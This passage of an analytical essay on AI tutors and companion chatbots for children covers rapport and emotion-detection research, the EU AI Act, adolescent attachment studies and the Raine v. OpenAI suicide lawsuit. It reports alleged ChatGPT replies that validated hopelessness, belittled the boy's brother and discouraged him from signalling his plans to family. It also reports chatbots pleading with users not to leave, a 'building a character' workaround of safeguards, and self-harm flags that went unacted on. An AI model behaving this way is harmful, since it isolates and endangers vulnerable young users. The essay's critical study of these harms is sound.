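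The stories were meant to teach the children 24 words. The average score rose from 13.4 before the sessions to 18.9 afterwards. From the fifth session, 12 children heard stories matched to their language ability and five heard unmatched ones. The matched group gained about 6.9 words and the other group 2.5. The groups were small and uneven, but this result supports adjusting the difficulty of the lesson, which a tutor can do without acting as a child's friend.

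To measure rapport, the researchers compared how the child and the robot used small words such as "the" and "and", because people who get on well tend to use them in similar ways. Children with higher rapport scores copied more of the robot's phrases in their own stories. Children who copied more phrases tended to score higher on vocabulary, though this link did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set because they made many comparisons. Rapport was not significantly linked to vocabulary scores.

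The paper's abstract describes the study as the first empirical support for the idea that rapport may affect how children learn from peers. The results support that idea only indirectly, through the copying. The researchers acknowledge that the measure was also questionable, because it had mostly been used with adults and some children said very little. Nearly 88% of the children called Green a friend, so most had formed some sort of tie, but the study couldn't show that this helped them learn any words.

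A companion experiment suggests a more honest way to build rapport. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, tested a robot with 86 children aged 3 to 8. For some children the robot matched their way of speaking, told them it was bad at hearing and speaking, or did both. The longer study's paper reports that these behaviours increased children's copying, positive emotion and acceptance of the robot. A talking tutor can truthfully tell a child that it often mishears, which gives the child an explanation for the tutor's odd replies other than being disliked.

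### Language-model tutors

Modern tutors can produce a sympathetic sentence about almost anything, so the AutoTutor experiment would now be easy to repeat with children. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned minors to a warm or a neutral language-model tutor and measured their learning, though one may exist, since new studies in this field appear quickly.

The nearest evidence, which is weaker, comes from *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), which examined how confused students responded to a language-model tutor's replies. Replies that acknowledged difficulty or offered encouragement had no detectable link with better understanding or less confusion in the student's next message. The study compared replies that varied naturally, so it can't establish cause. It also covered only that one message,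 and encouragement might matter more for whether a student comes back the next day.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. The trial showed what can happen when pupils get frustrated, though it didn't test warmth. Human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and could change its messages. Pupils in these sessions were 5.5 percentage points more likely to succeed on a new topic than pupils taught by human tutors alone, though the uncertainty range was 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

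The supervising tutors found that the model sometimes kept asking questions after pupils had run out of patience. One tutor said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question, so the tutor overrode the software. These pupils needed fewer questions. A kinder tone wouldn't have given them that, and neither would AutoTutor's design, which changed how much sympathy the software expressed but not how it taught.

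### Why the guesses go wrong

The same signal can indicate different feelings. A pupil who stops typing may be bored, stuck, upset or away from the keyboard. D'Mello and colleagues point out that boredom and frustration, though both unpleasant, call for different responses. Even a correct guess of boredom leaves the cause unknown, because work can be boring when it is too easy, too hard or apparently pointless. They cite a study in which telling less able students that maths was relevant to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening. A tutor that responded to boredom with this message could make things worse for the pupils who were struggling most.

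Detectors may also make more errors with some groups of children than with others. A detector trained mostly on adults could misread children, and one trained on typical faces could misread an autistic pupil who rarely makes eye contact. A pupil writing in a second language may sound abrupt without being angry. None of the experiments above measured such differences between groups of children, so a school with many pupils unlike those in the training data cannot rely much on a good average score.

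Rare feelings lead to the same false guesses as rare wishes, and these cost more when a detector alerts staff. Take an invented school system with 2,000 pupils, 20 of whom are seriously distressed on a particular evening. Suppose the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- It raises 18 correct alerts (90% of 20).
- It raises 99 false alerts (5% of 1,980).
- Of the 117 alerts, about 85% are false.
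- Two distressed pupils get no alert at all.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff need nearly ten hours for one evening's alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce false alerts to about 20, but just over half of all alerts would still be false, and a stricter detector would probably miss more than two distressed pupils.

The same detector would do much better with boredom, because boredom is common. If 18% of the 2,000 pupils were bored, the rate in the AutoTutor studies, it would flag 324 pupils correctly and 82 wrongly, so about a fifth of its flags would be false. A false flag would also matter less, since the tutor could just offer a different sort of question. Automatic responses are therefore easier to justify for everyday feelings about the work than for serious distress.

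Tutors still shouldn't ignore distress, and under England's standards for AI in schools, products are expected to detect it. But a person should look into any alert, and the tutor shouldn't treat the alert as proof that the child is distressed.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools

A school in the European Union almost certainly couldn't use the 2010 AutoTutor today. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and consent from pupils or parents doesn't lift it.

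It is less clear whether the ban covers a tutor that reads only text. The article doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission reads the two provisions together and concludes that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. This includes faces, voices, posture and the way a person types, but not the written words alone.

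This produces an odd boundary. A school's tutor may infer that a pupil is lonely from the message "everyone's out again", but not from slow, hesitant typing. A tutor that listens may analyse a transcript of the pupil's words, but not the tremble in the pupil's voice. The distinction makes some sense, because pupils can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces, but a guess based on text can be just as wrong and may concern something more private. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually read the article more broadly.

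The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Medical reasons cover uses such as therapy, and safety means protecting life and health. General monitoring of stress or well-being doesn't qualify. A supplier therefore couldn't justify putting an emotion-reading camera in every classroom by calling it a well-being tool.

Under the guidelines, this ban also covers emotion recognition in a language-learning app that a school requires, but not in one that someone uses independently. A 12-year-old whose parents buy a tutor for use at home therefore has less protection than a classmate using the same product for school, even though the child at home is less likely to have a teacher nearby to notice when the tutor misreads their feelings.

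### Rapport that serves the lesson

Since the ban does not cover text, schools and suppliers need their own rule for what a tutor does with a pupil's feelings. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker propose one in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 opinion article in a paediatrics journal. They say rapport with minors should always serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring or therapy, and the product should never try to build attachment for its own sake.

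They worry that children trust such products too readily. In a study they cite, 65% of children aged 6 to 10 believed that an AI assistant could be a friend, and 41% thought they could trust one with a secret. They also object to chatbots telling young people "I can tell you're sad", because such statements exploit adolescents' need to belong. AutoTutor's remarks about dull material suggest that a tutor can respond to a feeling without claiming to know what the pupil feels.

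The rule is useful when a product mixes teaching with affection. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) used a marking guide under which a tutor with good empathy should "form a bond" with the student. But the guide's examples are behaviours such as praising a correct step, blaming the difficulty of the material and asking what "we" should do next, all of which can help a pupil continue working. A developer could keep these behaviours and drop the bond from the marking guide without reducing the help a pupil gets with the lesson.

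DinoCompanion, a robot for children aged 2 to 10, is harder to judge. In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) base it on attachment theory, which holds that children need a dependable caregiver who comforts them and encourages them to explore. In their example, the robot plays Harry Potter and helps a six-year-old with a puzzle, reminding the child of an earlier success. That exchange alone would pass the test, because the encouragement helps the child with the puzzle. But the researchers want the robot to act as an attachment figure, which the rule forbids.

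Its training method also shows how engagement can compete with safety. Each possible reply gets a preference score from 1 to 7 and a risk score from 0 to 4. The method multiplies the risk score by a weight, which starts at 0.45 and grows with the model's uncertainty, and subtracts the result from the preference score. In an invented example that ignores uncertainty, an appealing reply with a preference of 6 and a risk of 2 scores 5.1 (6 − 0.45 × 2), while a plainer reply with a preference of 4 and no risk scores 4. A separate filter blocks replies above a set level of risk, but below that level a riskier reply can still outscore a safer one if it is appealing enough. Adolescents often prefer friend-like replies, so a company that trained a tutor for teenagers this way could easily end up with one that acts like a friend.

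But a company could get around the rule by claiming that attachment itself serves tutoring, because a pupil who loves the tutor practises more. Results from AutoTutor give this claim some support. Over the two sessions, students came to see the tutor as more like a human one, especially if they used the feeling-aware version, and this perception strongly predicted learning. But these were university students, and the perception was also linked to the quality of the tutor's feedback, so good feedback may have both made the tutor seem human and helped the students learn.

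To close the loophole, the company should have to show that the warm feature helps pupils of the relevant age learn more than they would with a tutor that teaches equally well without it. The company should also measure what happens when pupils stop using the tutor, because a feature that raises test scores could still leave some children dependent on it. On present evidence, it would be reasonable for a tutor to praise specific work and offer an easier step, but not to claim that it enjoys a pupil's company or misses the pupil, since no experiment described here shows that such claims help a child learn.

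If the rule is read narrowly and maths is the only permitted goal, a tutor told "I've been crying all day" should go back to question 7, which no decent teacher would do. The supplier and the school should include the pupil's safety among the tutor's stated goals. The tutor could then say that this sounds like a hard day, pause the exercise and help the pupil choose an adult to talk to. Its warmth would still have a purpose, and it wouldn't have to become the child's confidant.

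## Friend-like and openly artificial chatbots compared with adolescents

A digital tutor that encourages a pupil could try to prevent a misunderstanding by stating that it is an AI and has no feelings. The statement is honest and easy to add, and some laws now require a version of it. But some children already know that a chatbot is a machine and still treat it like company, as in Jayathilake and Ma's review. A reminder can help them only if it changes how close they feel to the chatbot or how much they rely on it.

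### One problem, two styles

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, compared a friend-like chatbot with an openly artificial one. They recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed everyone two written conversations in random order. In both, a student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and by the end the student is thinking of talking to the group about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the conversations, which were 175 and 179 words long.

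The "relational" chatbot talks like a close friend. It tells the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," and ends by saying that it is proud of them and has their back whatever happens.

The "transparent" chatbot is kind but impersonal. Its first reply includes "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". After that, it never mentions itself and refers instead to what many students feel or what research suggests.

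The experiment compared two whole ways of talking, and only one sentence in the transparent version disclosed anything about AI. GPT-4.5's draft had a second reminder, which the final version left out. In the transparent version, the student also raises an extra worry, about seeming annoying, and gets more practical advice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the individual cues from the tone.

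To isolate the effect of the disclosure, researchers would need four versions: a warm chatbot with and without the sentence about feelings, and an impersonal one with and without it. The experiment lacks the combination that matters most for a tutor, warm encouragement with an honest statement about feelings. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that openness about a machine's limits reduces closeness and trust, even among young children, so the sentence may well have some effect by itself.

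### How the adolescents rated them

The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 straight after reading its conversation. These are the average scores:

| Rating | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The two chatbots' ratings differed most on emotional closeness, the rating most directly relevant to attachment. Every adolescent read both conversations in random order, so the difference in wording very probably caused the difference in ratings. Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five measures. The adolescents' age had no clear link with how human-like they found either chatbot.

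Kim and colleagues' results are poor evidence that the two chatbots seemed about equally helpful. They draw that conclusion because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.082), but it missed significance only narrowly. At 0.41 points, it was also wider than the 0.31-point gap in trust, which they do count as a real difference. A supplier that adopts the transparent style should therefore expect some pupils to find the tutor less helpful, and perhaps to open a friendlier chatbot in another window.

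The impersonal style made the transparent chatbot seem less human to these adolescents. It still scored 3.30 for being human-like, which is above the middle of the scale, even though it had just denied having feelings.

After reading both conversations, the adolescents chose which chatbot they would rather talk to in real life. Of those who wanted to talk to at least one, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents didn't want to talk to either, compared with about 35 who chose the transparent one. Kim said on a podcast by Children and Screens, an American organisation concerned with children and digital media, that some who preferred the transparent chatbot found the relational one creepy or felt that it tried too hard.

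Parents choosing a chatbot for their child were more likely than the adolescents to pick the transparent one (29%), though 53% still picked the relational one. The comparison is a little unfair because the parents' answer options described the chatbots as the friendly "best-friend" and the honest "helper", while the adolescents saw only "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". The word "honest" may have led some parents to pick the transparent chatbot.

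### Who wanted the friend-like chatbot

The adolescents also answered questionnaires about their stress and anxiety, and parents described their child's relationships with family and peers. On these scales, a score of 50 is average for a reference population, and about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Their stress was also higher (55.8 against 51.6), and their parents gave their family relationships lower scores (46.6 against 51.9). Their peer relationships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly worse than those of adolescents who preferred the transparent one. Parents' ratings of depression showed no clear difference.

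The paper's title calls the adolescents who were especially drawn to the relational style "socially and emotionally vulnerable", which is too strong for these numbers. Their average anxiety was almost the same as the reference population's. The contrast between the groups is largely due to the unusually low anxiety of the few who chose the transparent chatbot.

These findings don't show that a friend-like style harms anyone, because a preference between two conversations isn't a harm and the study didn't measure dependence. An anxious adolescent may want a comforting reply. It's also possible that using chatbots had already made some of these adolescents more anxious or withdrawn, since 58% of the sample had used companion apps. Or something else, such as parents' attitude to technology, could affect both life at home and the child's view of chatbots. Kim and colleagues say they can't tell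 these explanations apart.

To test for harm, researchers would randomly assign adolescents to a friend-like or an openly artificial chatbot for several weeks, then compare their sleep, their time with friends and how they feel when the trial ends. They would need to plan carefully for participants who became attached to the chatbot.

The link with preference still matters for a tutor's settings. If a supplier lets pupils choose a "friendly mode", those with less support at home may be more likely to turn it on. The most relationship-like version would then go to the children who might find it hardest to give up, though they might also benefit most from some warmth. Kim told Children and Screens that she would make the transparent style the default unless a product absolutely needs social cues, a position she called fairly conservative.

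### Teenagers who knew it was artificial

Reading a short conversation is very different from chatting to the same character for months. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what young users of companion chatbots write about the experience on Reddit. They filtered 895,600 posts from 260 communities by keyword, then used a language model to pick out those that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written. They extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, used software to sort them into topics, and read samples to interpret and group the topics.

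Many users described benefits. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to confess their feelings to a crush. Others described distress despite knowing that the chatbot was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. After an update changed a character's personality, a user wrote about the character as if it had died.

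The way some of these products behave helps explain the guilt. Users reported that when they said they would be away for a while, the character replied as though it was upset and didn't want them to go. That reply is more vivid than a notice at the top of the screen that reads "this is an AI", and it arrives just as the user is leaving. Stopping the chatbot from pleading would help much more than improving the notice.

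*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, covered 318 posts about Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The posts came from 291 users who said they were 13 to 17. The researchers found attachment to a character in 43 posts and frustration at being unable to cut down in 60.

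In some of these posts, knowing that the chatbot was artificial made things worse. One teenager felt anxious when away from the chatbot, then felt bad while chatting because it was fake. Another had sought out romantic, parental and best-friend characters, and felt even more isolated because they were only AI. Reminding users that a chatbot is not a person may be painful for those who have no one else. In 18 posts, users said they used the service less once they had more contact with people, such as new friends or a boyfriend. These posts are few, but they suggest a tutor worried about a lonely pupil should help the pupil find company as well as correct any false belief.

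Both studies heavily overrepresent problems with chatbots. People who feel fine about a chatbot have less reason to post about their reliance on it, and the researchers then favoured posts about difficulties. The earlier study searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". The later one gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and told the language model to favour passages about dependence. The 43 posts about attachment make up 13.5% of the earlier sample, but that figure doesn't measure the proportion of teenage users who become attached.

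Selection also leaves out cases where disclosure worked, since a teenager who read that a character was an AI and closed the app would probably never write about it. If at least some of the accounts are truthful, they refute the idea that knowing a character is an AI always protects teenagers, but they can't show how often it does.

The two studies aren't fully independent either, since they share researchers and may share some posts. Nobody verified the users' ages. The later study checked its age classifier on 1,000 posts and found that about 95% of those labelled teenage were labelled correctly, but that the classifier missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The chatbots were mostly companion chatbots, which people choose for company, so a school maths tutor might produce much weaker bonds.

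Namvarpour and colleagues propose three features that together make such a relationship seem mutual: the chatbot responds to what the user has just typed, keeps a shared history across conversations, and has a stable personality that seems to have a point of view. They drew this account from the posts, and the studies haven't tested it, but it helps explain why disclosure is weak. A chatbot that says "I have no feelings" contradicts only the last feature. A tutor that remembers a pupil's struggle with fractions and responds to tonight's bad mood still has the other two, and it needs both to teach well.

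### Four weeks of chatbot use by adults

The evidence about use over several weeks is better, but it comes from adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 participants, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

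These assignments made little clear difference to how participants fared. Whichever version they had, participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. This is a correlation, since participants chose how much extra time to spend, and loneliness may have led them to chat more.

The experiment didn't test disclosure, but its participants presumably all knew that ChatGPT was software, and some reported dependence anyway. A school could watch for a sharp rise in the hours a pupil spends with a tutor, and a teacher could then ask how things are going without treating the rise as proof of harm. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds for 12-year-olds.

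### Advice without attachment

Parents and specialists tend to set limits on the relationship with the chatbot rather than on the subject of the conversation. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held 26 interviews with American parents and people with a background in developmental psychology. The interviewees read extracts from Character.AI conversations that users aged 13 to 21 had donated.

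The parents generally accepted a chatbot that offered advice, information or ways of coping. One mother compared this to casual advice from a friend or a Google search, but did not want an AI to form an emotional connection with her child. Another parent said that children "don't need AI making them think this is my real friend".

They didn't oppose all emotional support, however. Many saw some value in a private outlet that helps a young person put a feeling into words, especially if they have nobody to confide in. They worried about support that fosters attachment or exclusivity, such as repeatedly telling a teenager that they are more mature than other people. By that standard, the relational chatbot in Kim's experiment does some things right, such as encouraging the student's plan to speak up again by calling it brave, but its promise to be there "anytime" should be cut.

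These are the opinions of a small group about companion products, so they show what some adults would accept, not what protects children. The interviewees wanted young people to know more than that a chatbot is artificial. They suggested a short introduction explaining that it has no emotions, and they wanted platforms to reveal what a character's designers intended. One asked what the designers wanted the conversation to look like, and whether that matched what the young person had in mind.

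### What else a tutor should disclose

The statement "I am an AI" leaves out the tutor's purpose, what it remembers and who reads the chat. These details can matter more to a pupil deciding what to type than the fact that the tutor is an AI.

Purpose covers what the tutor is for and who gains from its use. The tutor could tell a pupil who asks to stay longer that it is there for maths practice and that the session has a planned end. If the supplier earns more when pupils stay longer, an honest statement would have to include that too. Few suppliers would want to tell a 12-year-old this, which is a good reason to change the contract.

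A tutor should explain its memory to a child, who can easily mistake it for care. Kim told Children and Screens that using a child's name and recalling earlier conversations are among the features that make a chatbot seem human. A child could take "I remembered you like football!" as a sign of affection. "Your saved notes mention football, so here's a football question" gives the same help and shows where the detail came from. The pupil should also know how long the notes last, who can delete them, and what happens to them if the school changes supplier. Namvarpour and colleagues found one Reddit user whose old chats had vanished, though they valued them, and another who feared that a service still kept data after they had switched the history off.

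Who will read a chat affects what a child will risk saying in it. A pupil who believes a chat is private may reveal something that then reaches a parent. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about when to tell parents. Many parents wanted alerts about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, whereas the experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, such as talk of suicide or repeated self-harm. One expert thought that no young person would willingly use a service that logged everything for parents. Whichever rule a school adopts, it needs to tell pupils before they confide, for the same reason that teachers mustn't promise secrecy in advance.

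It would also help with the request "Just tell my mum I finished". If the tutor sends no reports home and pupils know this, they have no reason to ask, and frightened pupils have less to fear.

A child who clicks through four paragraphs at sign-up will probably remember none of them a few months later. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating reminders, but they didn't test repetition, because their transparent conversation contained only one reminder. It seems more sensible to give each piece of information when it becomes relevant than to repeat it in every reply. If a child asks "Did you miss me?", the tutor should say plainly that it has no feelings. If the child asks "Can you keep a secret?", it should explain who might read what the child writes.

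Disclosure can correct a false belief and help a pupil decide what to share, but a 12-year-old whose school requires a particular tutor can't refuse to use it after learning that it stores every conversation. Whether or not the pupil has read the notice, the supplier and the school have to stop the tutor from pleading with pupils, set when sessions end and decide who answers an alert.

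## Raine v. OpenAI and the company's rules for users under 18

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

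ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, but many teenagers use it as a tutor. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, says in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That category is very broad, but the use described at the start of the Raines' account clearly falls within it.

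### From homework to confiding

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines describe Adam's early questions about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. In October he used ChatGPT to study California's driving laws. He also asked about universities and how to become a doctor. His parents allege that ChatGPT praised his curiosity throughout and kept offering to continue.

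In late autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely and had no happiness. It allegedly explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, without suggesting that he see a mental health professional. He wrote that his dog and grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk more or help him remember the dog and his grandmother. When he described life as meaningless, it named the philosophies closest to his view and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

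A thoughtful friend might have given any of those replies, but a teacher in England who heard a pupil say what Adam said should have spoken to the safeguarding lead at once. If the Raines' account is right, Adam had told only the chatbot, which kept the conversation going.

The later replies that the Raines quote are much worse. Some agreed with Adam's hopelessness and told him it made sense. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from lawyers on the family's side, describes constant validation as the chief tool of GPT-4o, the version he used. Such sycophancy can be especially harmful to a person in despair, who needs somebody to disagree.

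Other replies set ChatGPT against his family. Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. It allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. That reply grants affection and also belittles the one person he had just named as close. (Another family's lawsuit concerns a chatbot that allegedly took a teenager's side against his parents.)

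The most serious alleged reply about secrecy came when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and suggested that their chat be the first place where someone really saw him. Adam had come very close to asking a person for help, and if the quotation is accurate and complete, the reply directed him back to the software.

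The Raines blame all this on design choices, not a malfunction. They list a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going, and availability at any hour. A digital tutor may well have most of these features.

They also blame changes in OpenAI's written rules for its models. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse outright to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They allege that it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

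The timing doesn't show that the February change caused the increase. A teenager in growing distress might have written more under any rules. The rules, set out in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, are also a statement of aims, and a new edition needn't change the product immediately. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the text.

The Raines present the old refusal as the safer rule, which it clearly is for information about suicide methods but less clearly for loneliness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" resembles the guideline notice that Gabbo gave to a child who said "I love you", and a 16-year-old who gets it may conclude that the subject is shameful. A chatbot could instead respond kindly once, refuse any discussion of methods and focus on getting a person involved rather than keep him talking for months.

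### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, attributing the harm at least in part to Adam's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also argued that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that an increased dose of medication had made him worse.

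*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a critical commentary by Orlins, a New York public defender, lists further points from OpenAI's defence: that Adam was under 18 and used ChatGPT without parental consent, that he got round its safeguards by saying he was "building a character", and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

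Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the full chat logs are sealed. It is for the court to judge OpenAI's defence that a broken term of service reduces its liability, but anybody designing a tutor has to assume that 16-year-olds will break terms they have never read, and that some will claim to be writing a story.

The 100 referrals matter more for design. The figure of 1,275 in Orlins's title comes from the complaint, which also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. A message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions aren't a count of harmful replies. The number of referrals doesn't show how often Adam got help either, and a referral is much less effective if the same chatbot then resumes the conversation where it left off.

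*Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) describes another case, that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide. She reportedly confided suicidal feelings to a chatbot 55 times, and it allegedly gave her pep talks but never directed her to crisis support. Her parents are suing Character.AI. A chatbot should at least give a referral, but the Raine case suggests that even a great many referrals may not be enough.

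No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, and no settlement seems to have been made public by early November 2026. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a recent survey of suits against OpenAI, still reports the Raines' allegations alongside the company's denial. In April 2026, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a California court had combined a different suit against OpenAI with a dozen others, though it's unclear whether the Raines' suit is among them.

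States as well as families have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Why drift is hard to catch

The alleged change from homework to confiding took months, and no single message marks when it happened. The same change could happen with a tutor built for schools. Suppose a 12-year-old asks only about fractions in the first week, mentions a bad day between two questions in the third, and by the sixth is talking about a bad day at the start of every session. A program that scans messages one at a time would find nothing to block, and it would be wrong to block any of them, because a child may mention a bad day to a tutor.

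A child can also grow close to a chatbot without asking for closeness. In the early exchanges that the Raines describe, Adam asks ChatGPT about his feelings and doesn't ask it to be his friend. It answers attentively, and each answer makes it a little more natural for him to confide again. Even a firm rule for how a tutor should answer "Will you be my friend?" would not have applied to these exchanges.

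Long conversations can also weaken the safeguards. After two hundred intimate exchanges, the model is very likely to produce another intimate reply. The instructions at the top are unchanged but make up a much smaller part of the text. A conversation can also become too long for the model to process in full. OpenAI states that ChatGPT then cuts the text, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts remain. The cuts could remove a user's remark about being 15 or a worrying message from three weeks ago.

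The *Model Spec* has a rule against this. The model should not let less authoritative text, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets OpenAI's higher-level principles. Under that rule, a hundred earlier affectionate replies do not justify another. The rule is good, but it only describes what the model should do, and earlier text can still influence the model because of how it works.

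Tracking how a pupil's use changes over time would catch more. By the Raines' count, Adam's daily chats rose roughly tenfold in three months, and anyone could have noticed that rise without reading the chats. A school could track whether a pupil's hours rise, how much of the pupil's typing concerns the lesson, how late the sessions run and how often the pupil returns on the same evening. The school would then be keeping a record of children's habits, and should tell them so.

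But detecting danger isn't enough. According to Orlins, the complaint states that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those figures are right, the software detected danger many times, yet the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations or sent messages to human reviewers with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

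A company has to decide in advance what to do at the 5th flag and at the 50th. Adding up the flags would have shown that one boy had been in trouble for months, whereas acting only on messages scored above 90% would have meant 23 decisions about individual messages. Limits on session length, which England's standards for schools address, would shorten each conversation but wouldn't stop a drift that runs from September to April.

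### The under-18 principles

In December 2025 OpenAI updated its *Model Spec* with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

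On intimacy, O'Leary writes that the principles prohibit romantic engagement and any encouragement of emotional dependence. A developer can check for romance by reading a single reply, but dependence is harder to check for because it builds up over time. "I'm always here for you" may be harmless when said once to a pupil with a difficult exam tomorrow, but harmful on the fortieth evening to a pupil who has stopped seeing friends. The ban on encouraging dependence is the most relevant to what the Raines describe and the hardest to enforce by testing single replies.

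OpenAI tells its model to take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. That plainly covers a teenager who is hiding signs of self-harm from a parent. It probably doesn't cover "Just tell my mum I finished", since unfinished homework isn't dangerous unless the pupil is afraid of what will happen at home. "Extra care" is looser than the rule for teachers in England, who may not promise a child secrecy about abuse. A school could give its tutor the same rule.

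On real-world support, the model should encourage teenagers to seek trusted help offline when a conversation becomes risky, and urge them to contact emergency or crisis services if the danger is imminent. This is the opposite of the alleged reply about Adam's brother, but the teenager still has to make the contact. A pupil who typed something because saying it aloud was too hard may not manage a phone call either, so a school's tutor should be able to alert someone itself.

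The principles on honesty prohibit claims that ChatGPT is human or sentient. This would rule out "I missed you" if OpenAI treats expressing a feeling as claiming to have it, as it should. It wouldn't clearly rule out "Still your friend", because people also use "friend" for things that are neither human nor sentient.

Any school that buys a tutor built on OpenAI's models has reason to know how these principles come to apply to a conversation. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed "root" rules, "system" rules from OpenAI, instructions from the developer who builds the product, the user's requests, and guidelines that the context can override. A system-level signal, which only OpenAI can send, can tell the model that the under-18 principles apply to a particular conversation.

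A supplier therefore shouldn't assume that its tutor follows the teenage rules just because ChatGPT does. It should ask OpenAI, write its own rules for minors into the developer's instructions, and test the result. It should state the important rules firmly, because users can override a guideline without mentioning it. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A pupil who writes to the tutor like a best friend could shift its tone in the same way if only a guideline governs it.

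### Age prediction and parental controls

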